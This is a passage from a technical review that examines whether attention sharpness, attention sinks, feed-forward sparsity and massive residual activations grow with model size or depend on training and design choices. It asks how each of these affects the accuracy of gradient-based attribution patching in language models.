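Ruscio and colleagues' figures offer some evidence that the number of layers and heads does not fully explain the differences between models. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, yet the larger model has lower entropy and a higher peak standard deviation. Qwen2.5 7B has fewer layers than the 3B model (28 versus 36), but its entropy is slightly lower. The suspicious zeros make both comparisons tentative.

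A clearer effect of size comes from outside language modelling. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simulated control tasks to estimate how much reward an action will eventually bring. When they scaled the same basic architecture from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters, attention entropy decreased substantially, and the average success rate on one group of tasks fell from 46% to 6%. When they added a training term that kept entropy near a target, larger networks performed better than smaller ones.

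These networks learn partly from their own earlier estimates, which can make their training unstable. Language models, by contrast, learn from fixed text and usually improve with size. The experiment shows that greater size can make attention collapse when nothing prevents it, but it is weak evidence about what happens in a language model that trains normally.

### Inactive heads and heads that can switch

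Gradient attribution correctly assigns almost nothing to the queries and keys of a head that keeps its attention on the first token in both prompts of a pair. Such a head also adds little to the residual stream. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vector is much shorter than the average for other tokens.

If the two prompts begin with the same token, its keys and values are identical in both, because no earlier tokens can affect them. Patching them therefore changes nothing, and activation patching and gradient attribution both give the sink an effect of zero.

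Despite that agreement, a model can still depend on its sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters with a start marker always in the first position. When they removed the marker at test time, the loss (a measure of prediction error) rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Comparing two prompts that both contain the marker can't reveal this dependence.

Chen and colleagues tested how much some very sharp heads matter by disabling three heads in Qwen3-0.6B whose normalised entropy had stayed below 0.06 on all 11 tasks. They describe these heads as behaving mostly like sinks. The model's score fell from 32 to 29 on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and from 50.5 to 46 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Disabling four heads with consistently high entropy reduced the scores to 7 on GSM8K and 18 on MMLU.

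The controls weaken this evidence that sharp heads are dispensable. Disabling three or four randomly chosen heads lowered the MMLU score by up to 5 points, about as much as disabling the sharp ones. The four high-entropy heads were all in the first two layers, where damage can affect every later layer. The experiment suggests that these three sharp heads matter about as much as typical heads, which doesn't mean they have no function.

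The distinction matters for a head that Barbero and colleagues describe in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends to the start marker by default but switches sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. In their example, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head contributes almost nothing by default and a great deal when it switches.

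Suppose a researcher runs a prompt in which the previous token is an apostrophe, and replaces the key at that position with the key from a prompt that differs only in that token. The head should then attend to the start marker again, and its large contribution should disappear. But the head's attention was sharp before the patch, so the gradient with respect to that key is close to zero and attribution patching predicts hardly any change.

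Patching in the other direction has a similar problem. The head starts by attending to the marker, where the gradient is also close to zero, and the apostrophe's key should shift its attention to the previous token. The true effect depends on the value at that position, which the patch doesn't change. If that value matters to the output, the key is a false negative in this direction too. These errors are predictions from the softmax formula, because Barbero and colleagues studied the head's attention but not its gradients.

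Some attributions involving this head are unaffected by the problem. Patching the head's whole output bypasses its softmax, so attribution patching can give the head a high score while missing the key that made it switch.

Apostrophes are rare in most texts, so this head's average weight on the start marker is probably high enough for it to count towards the sink rate. The Llama 3.1 figures therefore have two possible explanations. The larger models may have more heads that are almost always inactive, which would be harmless for gradients. Or they may have more specialised heads that attend to the first token until a particular pattern appears, in which case a higher sink rate would mean more opportunities for false negatives. The sink rate can't distinguish these explanations, because it averages over the positions where a head is inactive and those where it is active.

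### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

In Llama 3.1, the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the width of the vectors all increase together, so comparing these models can't show which of the three increases raises the sink rate. Sinks also become more common as training continues, so models at different stages of training aren't comparable. Barbero and colleagues reasonably assume that Meta trained the three sizes in much the same way, but the training conditions may still have differed.

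Small differences in training can change the sink rate a great deal. Among Barbero and colleagues' models of about 120 million parameters, the sink rate at a threshold of 0.3 ranged from 28% to 91%, depending on how they separated documents and where they placed the start marker, while the loss stayed between 2.67 and 2.70. This range in sink rate is about twice as wide as the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, although that gap was measured at a different threshold.

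Fine-tuning can also change entropy. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned the same model of about 2 billion parameters on either small or large grid puzzles. Its entropy on the test puzzles dropped to about 1 in the final layers after training on large grids, but stayed between 4.6 and 6.3 through much of the network after training on small ones. The researchers chose test puzzles on which the two versions performed differently, so a typical difference in entropy may be smaller. They also compared three types of model, and caution that differences between them combine the effects of architecture, training, tokenizer and size.

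The test texts have to match too. Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer, especially at strict thresholds. Entropy also depends on length. Chen and colleagues divide it by the logarithm of the length, which puts all texts on one scale, but a head may still have a different normalised entropy on a short sentence than on a long document.

Average entropy across heads can fall as models grow because more heads attend only to the first token, even if the other heads are no sharper. For example, if half of a model's heads attend only to the first token, with an entropy of zero, and the other half have an entropy of 2, the average is 1. If three-quarters of a larger model's heads attend only to the first token and the rest still have an entropy of 2, the average is 0.5.

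The measured entropy also depends on whether researchers average the heads' entropies or their attention weights. If two heads each put all their weight on a different token, both have an entropy of zero, but averaging their weights gives each token a weight of one half, with an entropy of 0.69. A fall in the entropy of the averaged weights may therefore only mean that the heads attend to more of the same tokens. Ruscio and colleagues' analysis combines the heads into one data point for each text and layer, so it can't show how many became sharper.

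Counting only first-token sinks can miss heads that focus on other tokens. In Ruscio and colleagues' analysis, every Llama head that specialised in one token focused on the start marker. The most common target was a comma in Qwen2.5 7B and the word "the" in the three Pythia models.

For a proper test, researchers would train a family of models on the same data, for the same number of tokens, with the same document format and maximum text length. They would first vary the width of the vectors while keeping the layers and heads fixed, then the number of layers, then the number of heads. They would run every model on the same test texts, split into the same tokens. They would record the slope p(1 − p) of the most attended token for every head and position, because averaging the weights first would hide the heads that switch.

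They would then run pairs of prompts and sort the heads into those that attend to the same token in both prompts and those that switch tokens. Patching the queries and keys of the second group would show how much of the total effect passes through heads that start out saturated. If that share rises with model size, gradient attribution has more opportunities to fail in larger models. If it stays flat while the sink rate rises, most of the additional sharpness is in heads where it doesn't make gradient attribution less reliable.

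## What do longer training, longer contexts and model design do to attention sharpness?

Attention scores grow during training, which sharpens attention, while longer texts dilute it. Developers can change both effects through the optimiser, the attention formula and the feed-forward step. Large models usually differ from small ones in several of these ways, so their lower entropy and higher sink rates may not be caused by their parameter counts.

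### Scores keep growing during training

In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) measure the sharpness of a softmax by β, the standard deviation of its scores. They argue that β grows as the cube root of training time in any softmax that has to learn a sharp distribution.

Their argument starts from a head that already ranks the positions correctly but whose scores are too close together, so that training only has to raise β. For each input, let Δ be the difference between the two highest scores, divided by β, so that Δ stays fixed as β grows. The second position receives a weight of about

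1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

when it should receive almost none. Once β is large, this error matters only for close calls, the inputs with Δ below roughly 1/β. Varied data always contain some close calls, and their share of the inputs is proportional to 1/β. The loss therefore falls as 1/β, and its slope with respect to β falls as 1/β². Gradient descent raises β in proportion to that slope:

dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², so β³ ∝ τ and β ∝ τ^(1/3)

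Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The loss falls as τ^(−1/3). β stops growing only when it approaches the value the task requires, which may be far away for a very sharp target.

Doubling the scores thus takes eight times as much training, but it can make gradient estimates much less accurate. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and a key patch moves the gap between their scores from 4 to −4. The gradient underestimates the change in attention weight sevenfold. If further training doubles all the scores, the same patch moves the gap from 8 to −8 and the underestimate grows to 186-fold, although the model is no larger and the head's function is unchanged.

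Liu and colleagues checked the law on saved checkpoints of Pythia-12B. The scores of its sharp heads broadly followed the one-third slope late in training, but the logits of the output head (the unembedding and final softmax) levelled off. The researchers drew the one-third line next to the attention curves for comparison, without fitting an exponent. They did fit the loss curves of all eight Pythia sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and found exponents close to one third, but many other theories also predict that loss falls as a power of training time.

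Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained a 160-million-parameter model to match the logits of an already trained model by squared error, which removes the output softmax from the training loss. The output head then stopped growing, but some attention heads kept growing at roughly the one-third rate, so the output softmax can't be the only source of the slow growth.

The law contains no term for model size. For a softmax over n random scores, Liu and colleagues put the boundary between diffuse and sharp at β = √(2 log n), which is about 3.9 for 2,048 positions. They then converted it into an entropy threshold. Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 12 billion parameters all had heads with entropy below the threshold, more often in later layers. Sharp heads therefore don't require a large model, although a larger one could still have more of them.

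Size could matter indirectly if larger models train for longer. A common rule, which Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) follow in *MERIT*, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model eight times the size then sees eight times as much text, and its attention scores would double if the batch size and learning rate stayed the same. But developers rarely keep them the same. Luo and colleagues raised the batch size with model size, so their GPT-2 models with 125 million, 355 million and 770 million parameters all took about 1,900 steps. Training on more text sharpens attention only if the model also takes more steps or larger ones.

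### When scores run away

The one-third law describes how scores grow slowly in healthy training. Scores can also grow so fast that training fails, and in 2023 two groups of researchers studied how this happens.

In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked attention entropy while training image, speech and text models. Low entropy and unstable training tended to occur together. When they doubled the learning rate of an image model, entropy in all its attention layers fell to near zero and training diverged. To test whether low entropy causes instability, they multiplied every attention score by ten during training. Doing this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, made training unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the model recovered but ended up less accurate than an undisturbed one.

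Zhai and colleagues also proved that the lowest entropy a head can reach falls roughly as Tσ·exp(−σ), where T is the number of tokens and σ measures how strongly the query and key matrices and the inputs can together stretch the scores. Because of the exponential, moderate growth in the weights can make attention collapse suddenly. They suggest that width might matter too, because with the Adam optimiser, the largest stretching factor of an update can grow with the square root of the matrix's width. A wider model's scores may therefore rise faster at the same learning rate.

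Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found direct evidence that increasing model size raises attention scores. They trained language models of several sizes at several learning rates and recorded the highest attention score in the first layer after 2,000 steps. Every run in which that score exceeded 10,000 later diverged. From the trend across sizes, they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. They then trained the model, and it diverged with a maximum score close to the prediction.

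Unlike the measurements on finished models, this is a controlled comparison of sizes, but it concerns the single highest score in runs close to failure. Developers of large models lower the learning rate or change the design to keep training stable, and researchers interpret the models that finished training. Small models reached the same instability at higher learning rates, so the risk depends on both size and learning rate. Large batches can also cause it, because they usually come with higher learning rates. Luo and colleagues saw maximum scores rise sharply in a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 trained with AdamW, and reduced them by changing only the optimiser.

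### Normalising and clipping the scores

Zhai and colleagues' remedy divides each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor and multiplies the result by a learned number, so that the stretching factor can change only smoothly. Wortsman and colleagues tested query-key normalisation, which rescales each query and key to a standard length before taking their dot product. Other researchers had introduced it for a 22-billion-parameter vision model. With this normalisation, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained stably at a learning rate of 0.3, 30 times the rate at which the 4.8-billion-parameter model without it diverged.

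The normalisation bounds the scores because a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. In the usual version, a query with d components gets a length of at most g_q√d, where g_q is the largest of the multipliers that the model learns for its components, and a key gets at most g_k√d. After division by √d, every score satisfies

|z| ≤ g_q g_k √d

With d = 128 and multipliers of 1, scores lie between −11.3 and 11.3, so they can differ by at most 22.6. A head needs a difference of only 18.4 to put 99% of its weight on one token out of a million. Attention can therefore still saturate under normalisation, and the model can widen the score range further by learning larger multipliers.

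Normalising queries and keys may still make a difference in practice. Liu and colleagues repeated their measurements on OLMo-2-13B, an open model that does this. Many later-layer heads in Pythia-12B fall well below the entropy threshold, but those in OLMo-2-13B fall at most slightly below it. OLMo-2-13B's sharpest heads are instead in the early layers, and the one that Liu and colleagues examined closely kept growing at about the one-third rate. OLMo 2 also differs from Pythia in its learning rate and in how its heads share keys and values, so normalisation may not be the cause. Google's Gemma 3 uses a similar normalisation, which *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) copied for its experiments with Muon, a newer optimiser.

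Muon made the old instability more common. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model with about a trillion parameters, describes a trial run of a 53-billion-parameter model in which Muon quickly drove the highest attention score past 1,000. Kimi K2's developers couldn't use query-key normalisation, because their type of attention stores keys in a compressed form and never builds them in full when the model runs. They developed query-key clipping instead. After each training step, they take the highest score S that each head produced on the current batch. If a head's S exceeds 100, they multiply both its query weights and its key weights by √(100/S). For example, if a head's highest score is 400, both sets of weights are halved, which divides its scores by four.

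Clipping changes the weights for later steps but not the attention formula. Only a small subset of heads ever needed it. During Kimi K2's training, the highest score rose quickly to 100, stayed there for about 30% of the steps, and then declined without further adjustment. This shows that extreme scores don't have to keep rising in a very large model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The decline doesn't refute the one-third law, which concerns the spread of scores within a single head.

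The cap is designed to prevent failed training runs and does little to prevent saturation. When a head attends to two positions, a difference of 8 between their scores already makes the gradient useless for large patches, and a cap of 100 permits differences many times larger. The technique has spread to NVIDIA's training library, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the model's developers used a cap of 100 for the main part of training and 200 for a final stage on texts of up to 256,000 tokens.

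### Giving idle heads somewhere else to go

Other designs aim to make attention sinks unnecessary. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models give each head a learned number s that competes with the scores, as Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Affine-Scaled Attention*:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(s) + Σₖ exp(zₖ))

With a learned sink, the attention weights on real tokens can sum to less than one, and the remainder contributes nothing to the output. An idle head no longer has to put its weight on the first token, so the sink rate should fall. In Bae and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, the learned sink reduced the weight on the first token, but much of the attention stayed on the sink and the first token together.

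The gradient problem remains after this change, because the slope of a weight with respect to its own score is still pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). If s takes nearly all the weight, the slope for every real token is close to zero, but a patch that raises one key's score far enough can still give that token most of the weight. A researcher who measured only first-token sinks would conclude that gpt-oss had less saturation than Llama 3.1, even though the saturated heads might just have moved their weight to s.

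*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, keeps the softmax unchanged and multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the vector at the current position. When the gate is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are. The team trained such models on 3.5 trillion tokens and found no attention sinks in them.

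Gating should make attribution patching more accurate for keys. If the gate is closed, patching a key at an earlier position can't open it, so the true effect and the gradient are both close to zero and attribution patching is accurate. But a patch to the residual stream at the current position can open the gate. The gate is a sigmoid, so its slope is nearly zero when it is closed, and the gradient can miss that effect as it misses a change in saturated attention. These predictions follow from the formulas and still need to be tested by measurement.

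Kimi K3, one of the largest open models at 2.8 trillion parameters, combines gated attention with a second mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention (Kimi, 2026). According to Kimi's model card, 24 of its 93 layers use gated attention and 69 use delta attention. Delta attention belongs to a family of methods called linear attention, which originated in removing the softmax (SemiAnalysis, 2026). About three-quarters of the model's attention layers therefore have no softmax to saturate. However, these layers do have gates, like the LSTMs in which Hao found that gradients vanished, so the gates may saturate instead.

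### Longer texts spread attention out

Context length pushes the other way. If all of a head's scores lie within a range δ, then the weight on any of n positions satisfies

exp(−δ)/n ≤ pⱼ ≤ exp(δ)/n

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* proves that every attention weight shrinks towards zero as n grows with δ fixed. It also shows that δ is bounded in any trained transformer with a finite vocabulary. The paper tests a small model with one attention head, trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The model's attention was sharp on sets of that size but spread out steadily on larger ones.

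A head that puts 99% of its weight on one of 1,024 tokens and shares the rest equally needs a score difference of 11.5 between the top token and the others. With the same scores, the top token would get 44% of the weight in a text of 131,072 tokens and only 9% in a text of about a million. The slope p(1 − p) rises from 0.01 to 0.25 and then falls to 0.08. Dilution has moved the head off the plateau, so a gradient estimate for the top token's key would be much better in the longer texts than in the short one.

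The same paper measured δ in two sizes of Gemma on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over heads was 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter one. With a δ of 5.8, a head can put at most about 8% of its attention weight on one token in a text of that length. But the largest δ was 14.78 in the smaller model and 32.74 in the larger. Size seems to have affected the extreme heads much more than the typical one, which fits Kimi K2's finding that only a few heads have exploding scores. But two models are a small sample, and one text may not be representative.

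### Multiplying scores by log n

A relevant token keeps its attention weight in a longer text only if its score advantage grows with log n, where n is the number of tokens. Some developers therefore multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with log n, so that their models can still find one relevant sentence in a very long text.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, analyse a simplified case in which each token has a similarity of 1 to itself and ρ to every other token. They multiply the similarities by c log n. Since exp(c log n) equals nᶜ, the weight that a token puts on itself is then

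nᶜ / (nᶜ + (n − 1)n^(cρ))

When ρ = 0.5, the critical value of c is 2, at which a token's attention weight on itself stays near one half at any context length. If c is 1, this weight falls from 3% at 1,000 tokens to 0.1% at a million, and all tokens drift towards the same average. If c is 3, it rises from 97% to 99.9% over the same range, and each token eventually attends only to itself. In this model, attention eventually becomes uniform if the scaling factor grows more slowly than log n, and tokens eventually stop exchanging information if it grows faster.

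This case is highly idealised, because the query, key and value matrices all leave the vectors unchanged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a rival analysis, which treats the scores as random, gives a critical factor of √(log n). Liu and colleagues also assume random scores, so their boundary between diffuse and sharp attention has the same form. Real heads probably fall between the idealised case and the random one, with some scores that reflect meaning and many that are close to noise.

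Log n scaling can more than undo the benefit of dilution for gradients in heads that are already sharp, while leaving diffuse heads diffuse. Log n doubles between 1,024 tokens and about a million, so the score difference of the head in the earlier example would rise from 11.5 to 23. At a million tokens, the head would then put 99.99% of its weight on the top token, instead of 9% without the scaling. Its slope would fall to 0.0001, a hundredth of what it was in the short text.

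Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *Scale-invariant attention*, found a similar effect on average in small language models they trained. Without scaling, attention entropy rose with the length of the text, and log n scaling reduced it. But attention to the 100 most recent tokens still dropped quickly as texts got longer, so they propose a correction that depends on how far back each token is. They list the first Qwen models and Llama 4 among those that use log n scaling.

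### Size or design

The table shows how much recent open models differ in the parts of attention that affect saturation.

| Model | Change to standard attention | What can still saturate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, Gemma 3 | Normalised queries and keys | The softmax, within a limited range of scores |
| Kimi K2 | Scores clipped at 100 in training | The softmax |
| Motif 3 | Scores clipped at 100, later at 200 | The softmax |
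| gpt-oss | Learned sink | The softmax, with the weight on the sink |
| Qwen (2023), Llama 4 | Scores multiplied by a factor that grows with log n | The softmax, especially in long texts |
| Kimi K3 | Gates in 24 layers, linear attention in 69 | The softmax in 24 layers, and gates throughout |

A change outside attention can affect attention sharpness as much as model size does. Zhu and colleagues compared models of about 270 million parameters that differed only in the feed-forward step. One version used the GPT-2 design, and the other multiplied two signals together, as Llama does. At 3% of the way through training, entropy in the upper layers was 0.62 in the GPT-2 version and 0.71 in the Llama-style version.

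They also trained the ordinary version with the learning rate for the queries and keys in its upper half cut to a quarter of normal for a short period at the start. Those layers then became sharp after 20% of training instead of 3%, and the finished model predicted text slightly better. It also depended far less on where its upper layers attended. Disabling their queries and keys raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 17 points, compared with 146 in the normally trained model. Two models of the same size and almost the same quality can therefore differ greatly in how much their behaviour depends on the upper layers' attention scores, where saturation makes gradients misleading.

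Size itself has some effect on sharpness. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiment, larger models reach extreme scores at lower learning rates, and neither normalisation nor clipping keeps scores low enough to prevent saturation. But the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the attention formula all change sharpness at a fixed size, and developers revise them with almost every generation. A trend across the Pythia or Llama 3.1 models is therefore weak evidence about a model like Kimi K3, where most layers use attention without softmax. To know how far to trust gradients in a new model, researchers have to measure saturation in that model, on texts as long as the ones they intend to study.

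## Do activations outside attention become more concentrated as models grow?

Larger published models can still work with a larger share of their feed-forward activations removed, but a study that held the design fixed found that size had almost no effect. A few extreme values in the residual stream grow with model size in some model families but not in others. Both kinds of concentration can make gradient-based estimates of a patch's effect inaccurate, but only when the patch changes which neurons are active or removes one of the extreme values.

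### Sparsity and entropy

Activation sparsity is the share of a vector's components that are zero or too small to matter. Activation entropy applies the formula for attention entropy to the components' magnitudes, after dividing each by their total:

qᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σₖ |aₖ|

entropy = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

Sparsity and entropy can rank layers differently. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, of which 900 are at zero and the other 100 are equally active. Its sparsity is 90% and its entropy is log 100, or 4.61. In a second layer, one neuron has the value 1,000 and the other 999 have the value 1. Its sparsity is 0%, but its entropy is lower, at 4.14, because one neuron holds half of the total activation. Sparsity mostly reflects how many neurons are idle, while entropy also reflects how unequal the active ones are.

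### Neurons that a patch switches on

When a ReLU neuron's input is negative, its output and slope are both zero. If a patch raises the input from −3 to 2, the output rises by 2, but the gradient predicts no change. Most recent models use smoother functions such as SiLU, which multiplies the input by its own sigmoid. At an input of −6, the slope of SiLU is −0.012, so the gradient predicts that a patch raising the input to 2 will lower the output by 0.10. The output actually rises by 1.78.

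Kramár and colleagues avoid this error by patching a neuron's output instead of its input. In the ReLU example, the stored outputs for the two prompts are 0 and 2, so the patch δ is 2, which includes the jump. The gradient is needed only to estimate how that change affects the rest of the model. In the gated feed-forward steps of models like Llama, a neuron's output is the product of two signals, so patching the output covers both.

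The remedy works only when a researcher patches the neuron itself. When they patch an attention head or an input word, the gradient still passes through the inputs of all the neurons in later layers. If the patch would switch on an idle neuron in those layers, the gradient omits that neuron's contribution.

Idle neurons can be very common in models that use a squared ReLU, which is also flat for negative inputs. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of feed-forward activations were zero in NVIDIA's Nemotron-H 8B, so the gradient passes through only about 7% of the neurons at a typical token. It also reports that the share of zeros in a 162-million-parameter model rose from about 50% to 82% during training. The two models have different architectures, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size. As with attention sinks, a neuron that is idle in both prompts does not make the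 gradient less reliable.

### Feed-forward sparsity by model size

SiLU neurons almost never output exactly zero, so researchers measure sparsity by how many activations they can set to zero with little loss of accuracy. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept just enough of the largest activations in each feed-forward vector to make up a fraction p of its total magnitude, and set the rest to zero. They lowered p until average accuracy on nine tasks dropped by 1%. The critical sparsity is the share of activations set to zero at that point, and the table gives it for neuron outputs.

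| Family | Parameters | Critical sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 50.2%, 58.6%, 69.5%, 74.1% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B, 3B, 8B | 44.4%, 49.6%, 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 46.5%, 50.5%, 71.2%, 61.0%, 71.7%, 65.7% |

The trend is steady in Gemma and Llama but uneven in Qwen, whose width and depth don't grow together. Szatkowski and colleagues also computed the effective rank of the activations, which estimates how many independent directions they spread over. The effective rank fell relative to the number of dimensions in the vectors as models grew.

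However, critical sparsity depends on how well a model tolerates losing activations, as well as on how concentrated they are. The larger models kept their accuracy at lower values of p, so they could lose a larger fraction of the total magnitude. A model with more redundant neurons would have a higher critical sparsity even if its activations were no more concentrated. When Szatkowski and colleagues compared Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models at the same p, the share of gate activations removed looked similar in most middle layers, which suggests that much of the trend comes from tolerance.

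A more controlled experiment found hardly any trend. Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, trained models with 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 billion parameters, each in a ReLU and a SiLU version and with a similar ratio of width to depth. They ignored the neurons with the smallest outputs until perplexity rose by 1%, and called the share of neurons still in use the activation ratio, A. As the amount of training text D grew, A followed a different curve for each function:

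ReLU: A(D) = A₀ + exp(b − cDᵅ)

SiLU: A(D) = A₀ − c/Dᵅ

Training on more text makes ReLU models sparser and SiLU models denser, until the share of active neurons levels off at a limit A₀. Between the smallest and the largest model, this limit rose by 1.7 percentage points for ReLU and fell by 2.7 for SiLU. A ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters, trained on about 800 billion tokens, had a limit of 6.5%, close to those of the smaller models.

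The model sizes in the two studies barely overlap, so sparsity could still start to rise above a few billion parameters. The ratio of width to depth doesn't seem to explain the rise in sparsity in Gemma. In Luo and colleagues' smallest ReLU model, a higher ratio made activations denser, up to a ratio of about 114. The ratio increases from 44 in Gemma 3 1B to 87 in the 27B model, which should make the larger model's activations denser. Training data may matter more, since larger models approach their sparsity limit more slowly and developers don't train every size on the same amount of text.

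Neither study measures how many neurons are on a flat part of their activation function. A ReLU neuron with zero output is on the flat part or at its edge. But SiLU outputs zero at an input of zero, where its slope is 0.5, and a gated neuron can have a small output because the signal multiplying its activation is small. A SiLU model could therefore become sparser without more of its neurons being on a flat part.

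### Knowledge entropy during training

In *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) treat the second matrix of a feed-forward step as a memory, in which each neuron's output sets the weight of one stored vector. They average the size of each neuron's output over all the tokens in 2,000 training texts, compute the entropy of these averages in each layer, and add up the results to get what they call knowledge entropy. In checkpoints of two open models, OLMo 1B and 7B, this total fell throughout pretraining. Entropy fell in every layer, and most in the last one.

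Averaging over tokens changes what the entropy measures, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Luo and colleagues' seemingly opposite result for SiLU models, even though OLMo's neurons use a gated form of SiLU. If each token activates a different 100 of 1,000 neurons, the entropy for a single token is at most 4.61, while the averages can be completely even, with an entropy of 6.91. Both results would hold if each token came to use more neurons while the same few neurons became dominant across all tokens. A gradient attribution depends on the state of each neuron at one token, so a fall in knowledge entropy doesn't imply that more neurons are on a flat part of their activation function.

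Knowledge entropy is also hard to compare across model sizes. Its maximum is the sum over layers of the logarithm of the number of neurons in each layer, so a model with more or wider layers can score higher without spreading its activity more evenly.

### Massive activations and normalisation

The most extreme concentration is in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than ten values among tens of millions can be thousands of times larger than the rest. They call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. Massive activations occur in a few fixed components of the residual stream vector, usually at the first token and, in some models, also at punctuation or words such as "and".

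They matter for gradients because of layer normalisation. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector of d components by its root mean square:

yᵢ = γᵢxᵢ / rms(x), where rms(x) = √(Σₖ xₖ² / d)

Here the γᵢ are learned multipliers. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) prove in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that this step multiplies the gradient by at most the largest |γᵢ| divided by rms(x). A massive activation makes rms(x) large, which shrinks the gradient for every activation at that token.

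Suppose a vector has 4,096 components, one equal to 2,000 and the others to 0.2, and every γᵢ is 1. The root mean square is about 31, so each small component normalises to 0.0064. If a patch lowers the large component to 0.2, the root mean square drops to 0.2 and each small component normalises to 1. The gradient predicts an increase of only 0.0064, about 155 times too small. The error arises much as it does in saturated attention, because one large value makes the function almost flat and the patch removes that value.

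Patching between an ordinary pair of prompts rarely changes a massive activation much. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, and it is identical at a first token that both prompts share. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B with their averages, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 4.88. When they set those activations to zero instead, perplexity rose to 5,729. The danger is therefore greatest for methods that compare an activation with zero, such as gradient times input.

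Prompts that differ in punctuation or in their start marker are an exception. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) shows that Mistral-7B has massive activations at the first full stop of a text, or at the start marker if the text begins with one. Copying the residual stream between two such prompts can add or remove a massive activation.

### Do massive activations grow with size?

The Pythia models show the clearest trend. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) divided the largest activation by the median in nine of them, using ten texts. The ratio was 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 at 1.4 billion and 3,200 at 12 billion. With model size, it rose steeply up to about 1 billion parameters, levelled off, and rose again beyond 6 billion. During training, it peaked early and then declined in the first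 and last few layers, but was still increasing in the middle layers when training ended.

The effect on normalisation grows less than these ratios do. When one activation dominates a vector of d components, the root mean square is about that activation divided by √d, so the same activation raises it less in a wider vector. The three Pythia models have vectors of 128, 2,048 and 5,120 components. Dividing the ratios by √d gives about 7, 52 and 45, so the largest activation dominates normalisation no more at 12 billion parameters than at 1.4 billion.

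Massive activations change less regularly with model size in other families. In LLaMA2, Sun and colleagues found a smaller maximum in the 13B model (1,264) than in the 7B model, but values above 15,000 in the 70B model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. When they set massive activations to zero in three sizes of Gemma 3, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.9 to 172 in the 4B model but barely changed in the 1B and 12B models.

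Some very large models depend on massive activations. Oh and colleagues traced these activations to a single early feed-forward layer, which is layer 2 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama 3.1 405B. When they disabled five neurons in that layer, average perplexity rose from 8 to 123 in the 8B model, from 5 to 7,707 in Llama 3 70B and from 4 to 1,135 in the 405B model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the feed-forward step produces massive activations, and that the normalisation before it affects their size.

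Massive activations usually occur together with attention sinks, but training can separate them. When Chen and colleagues damped the gradients that reach the sink through the values, the massive activations shrank while the sinks remained. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) also finds that design changes can suppress either one without the other. A high sink rate in a large model is therefore weak evidence that normalisation will distort the model's gradients.

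### Sparser states on unfamiliar inputs

Concentration also varies with the input. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured top-k energy in the residual stream after the final layer, at the last token. Top-k energy is the share of a vector's summed squares that comes from its largest k% of components. It was higher for harder mathematics problems, questions with more answer options, contexts that contradicted what the model had learned, and longer texts. The effect was clear in averages over many examples but noisy for single ones, and it appeared mainly in the final layer.

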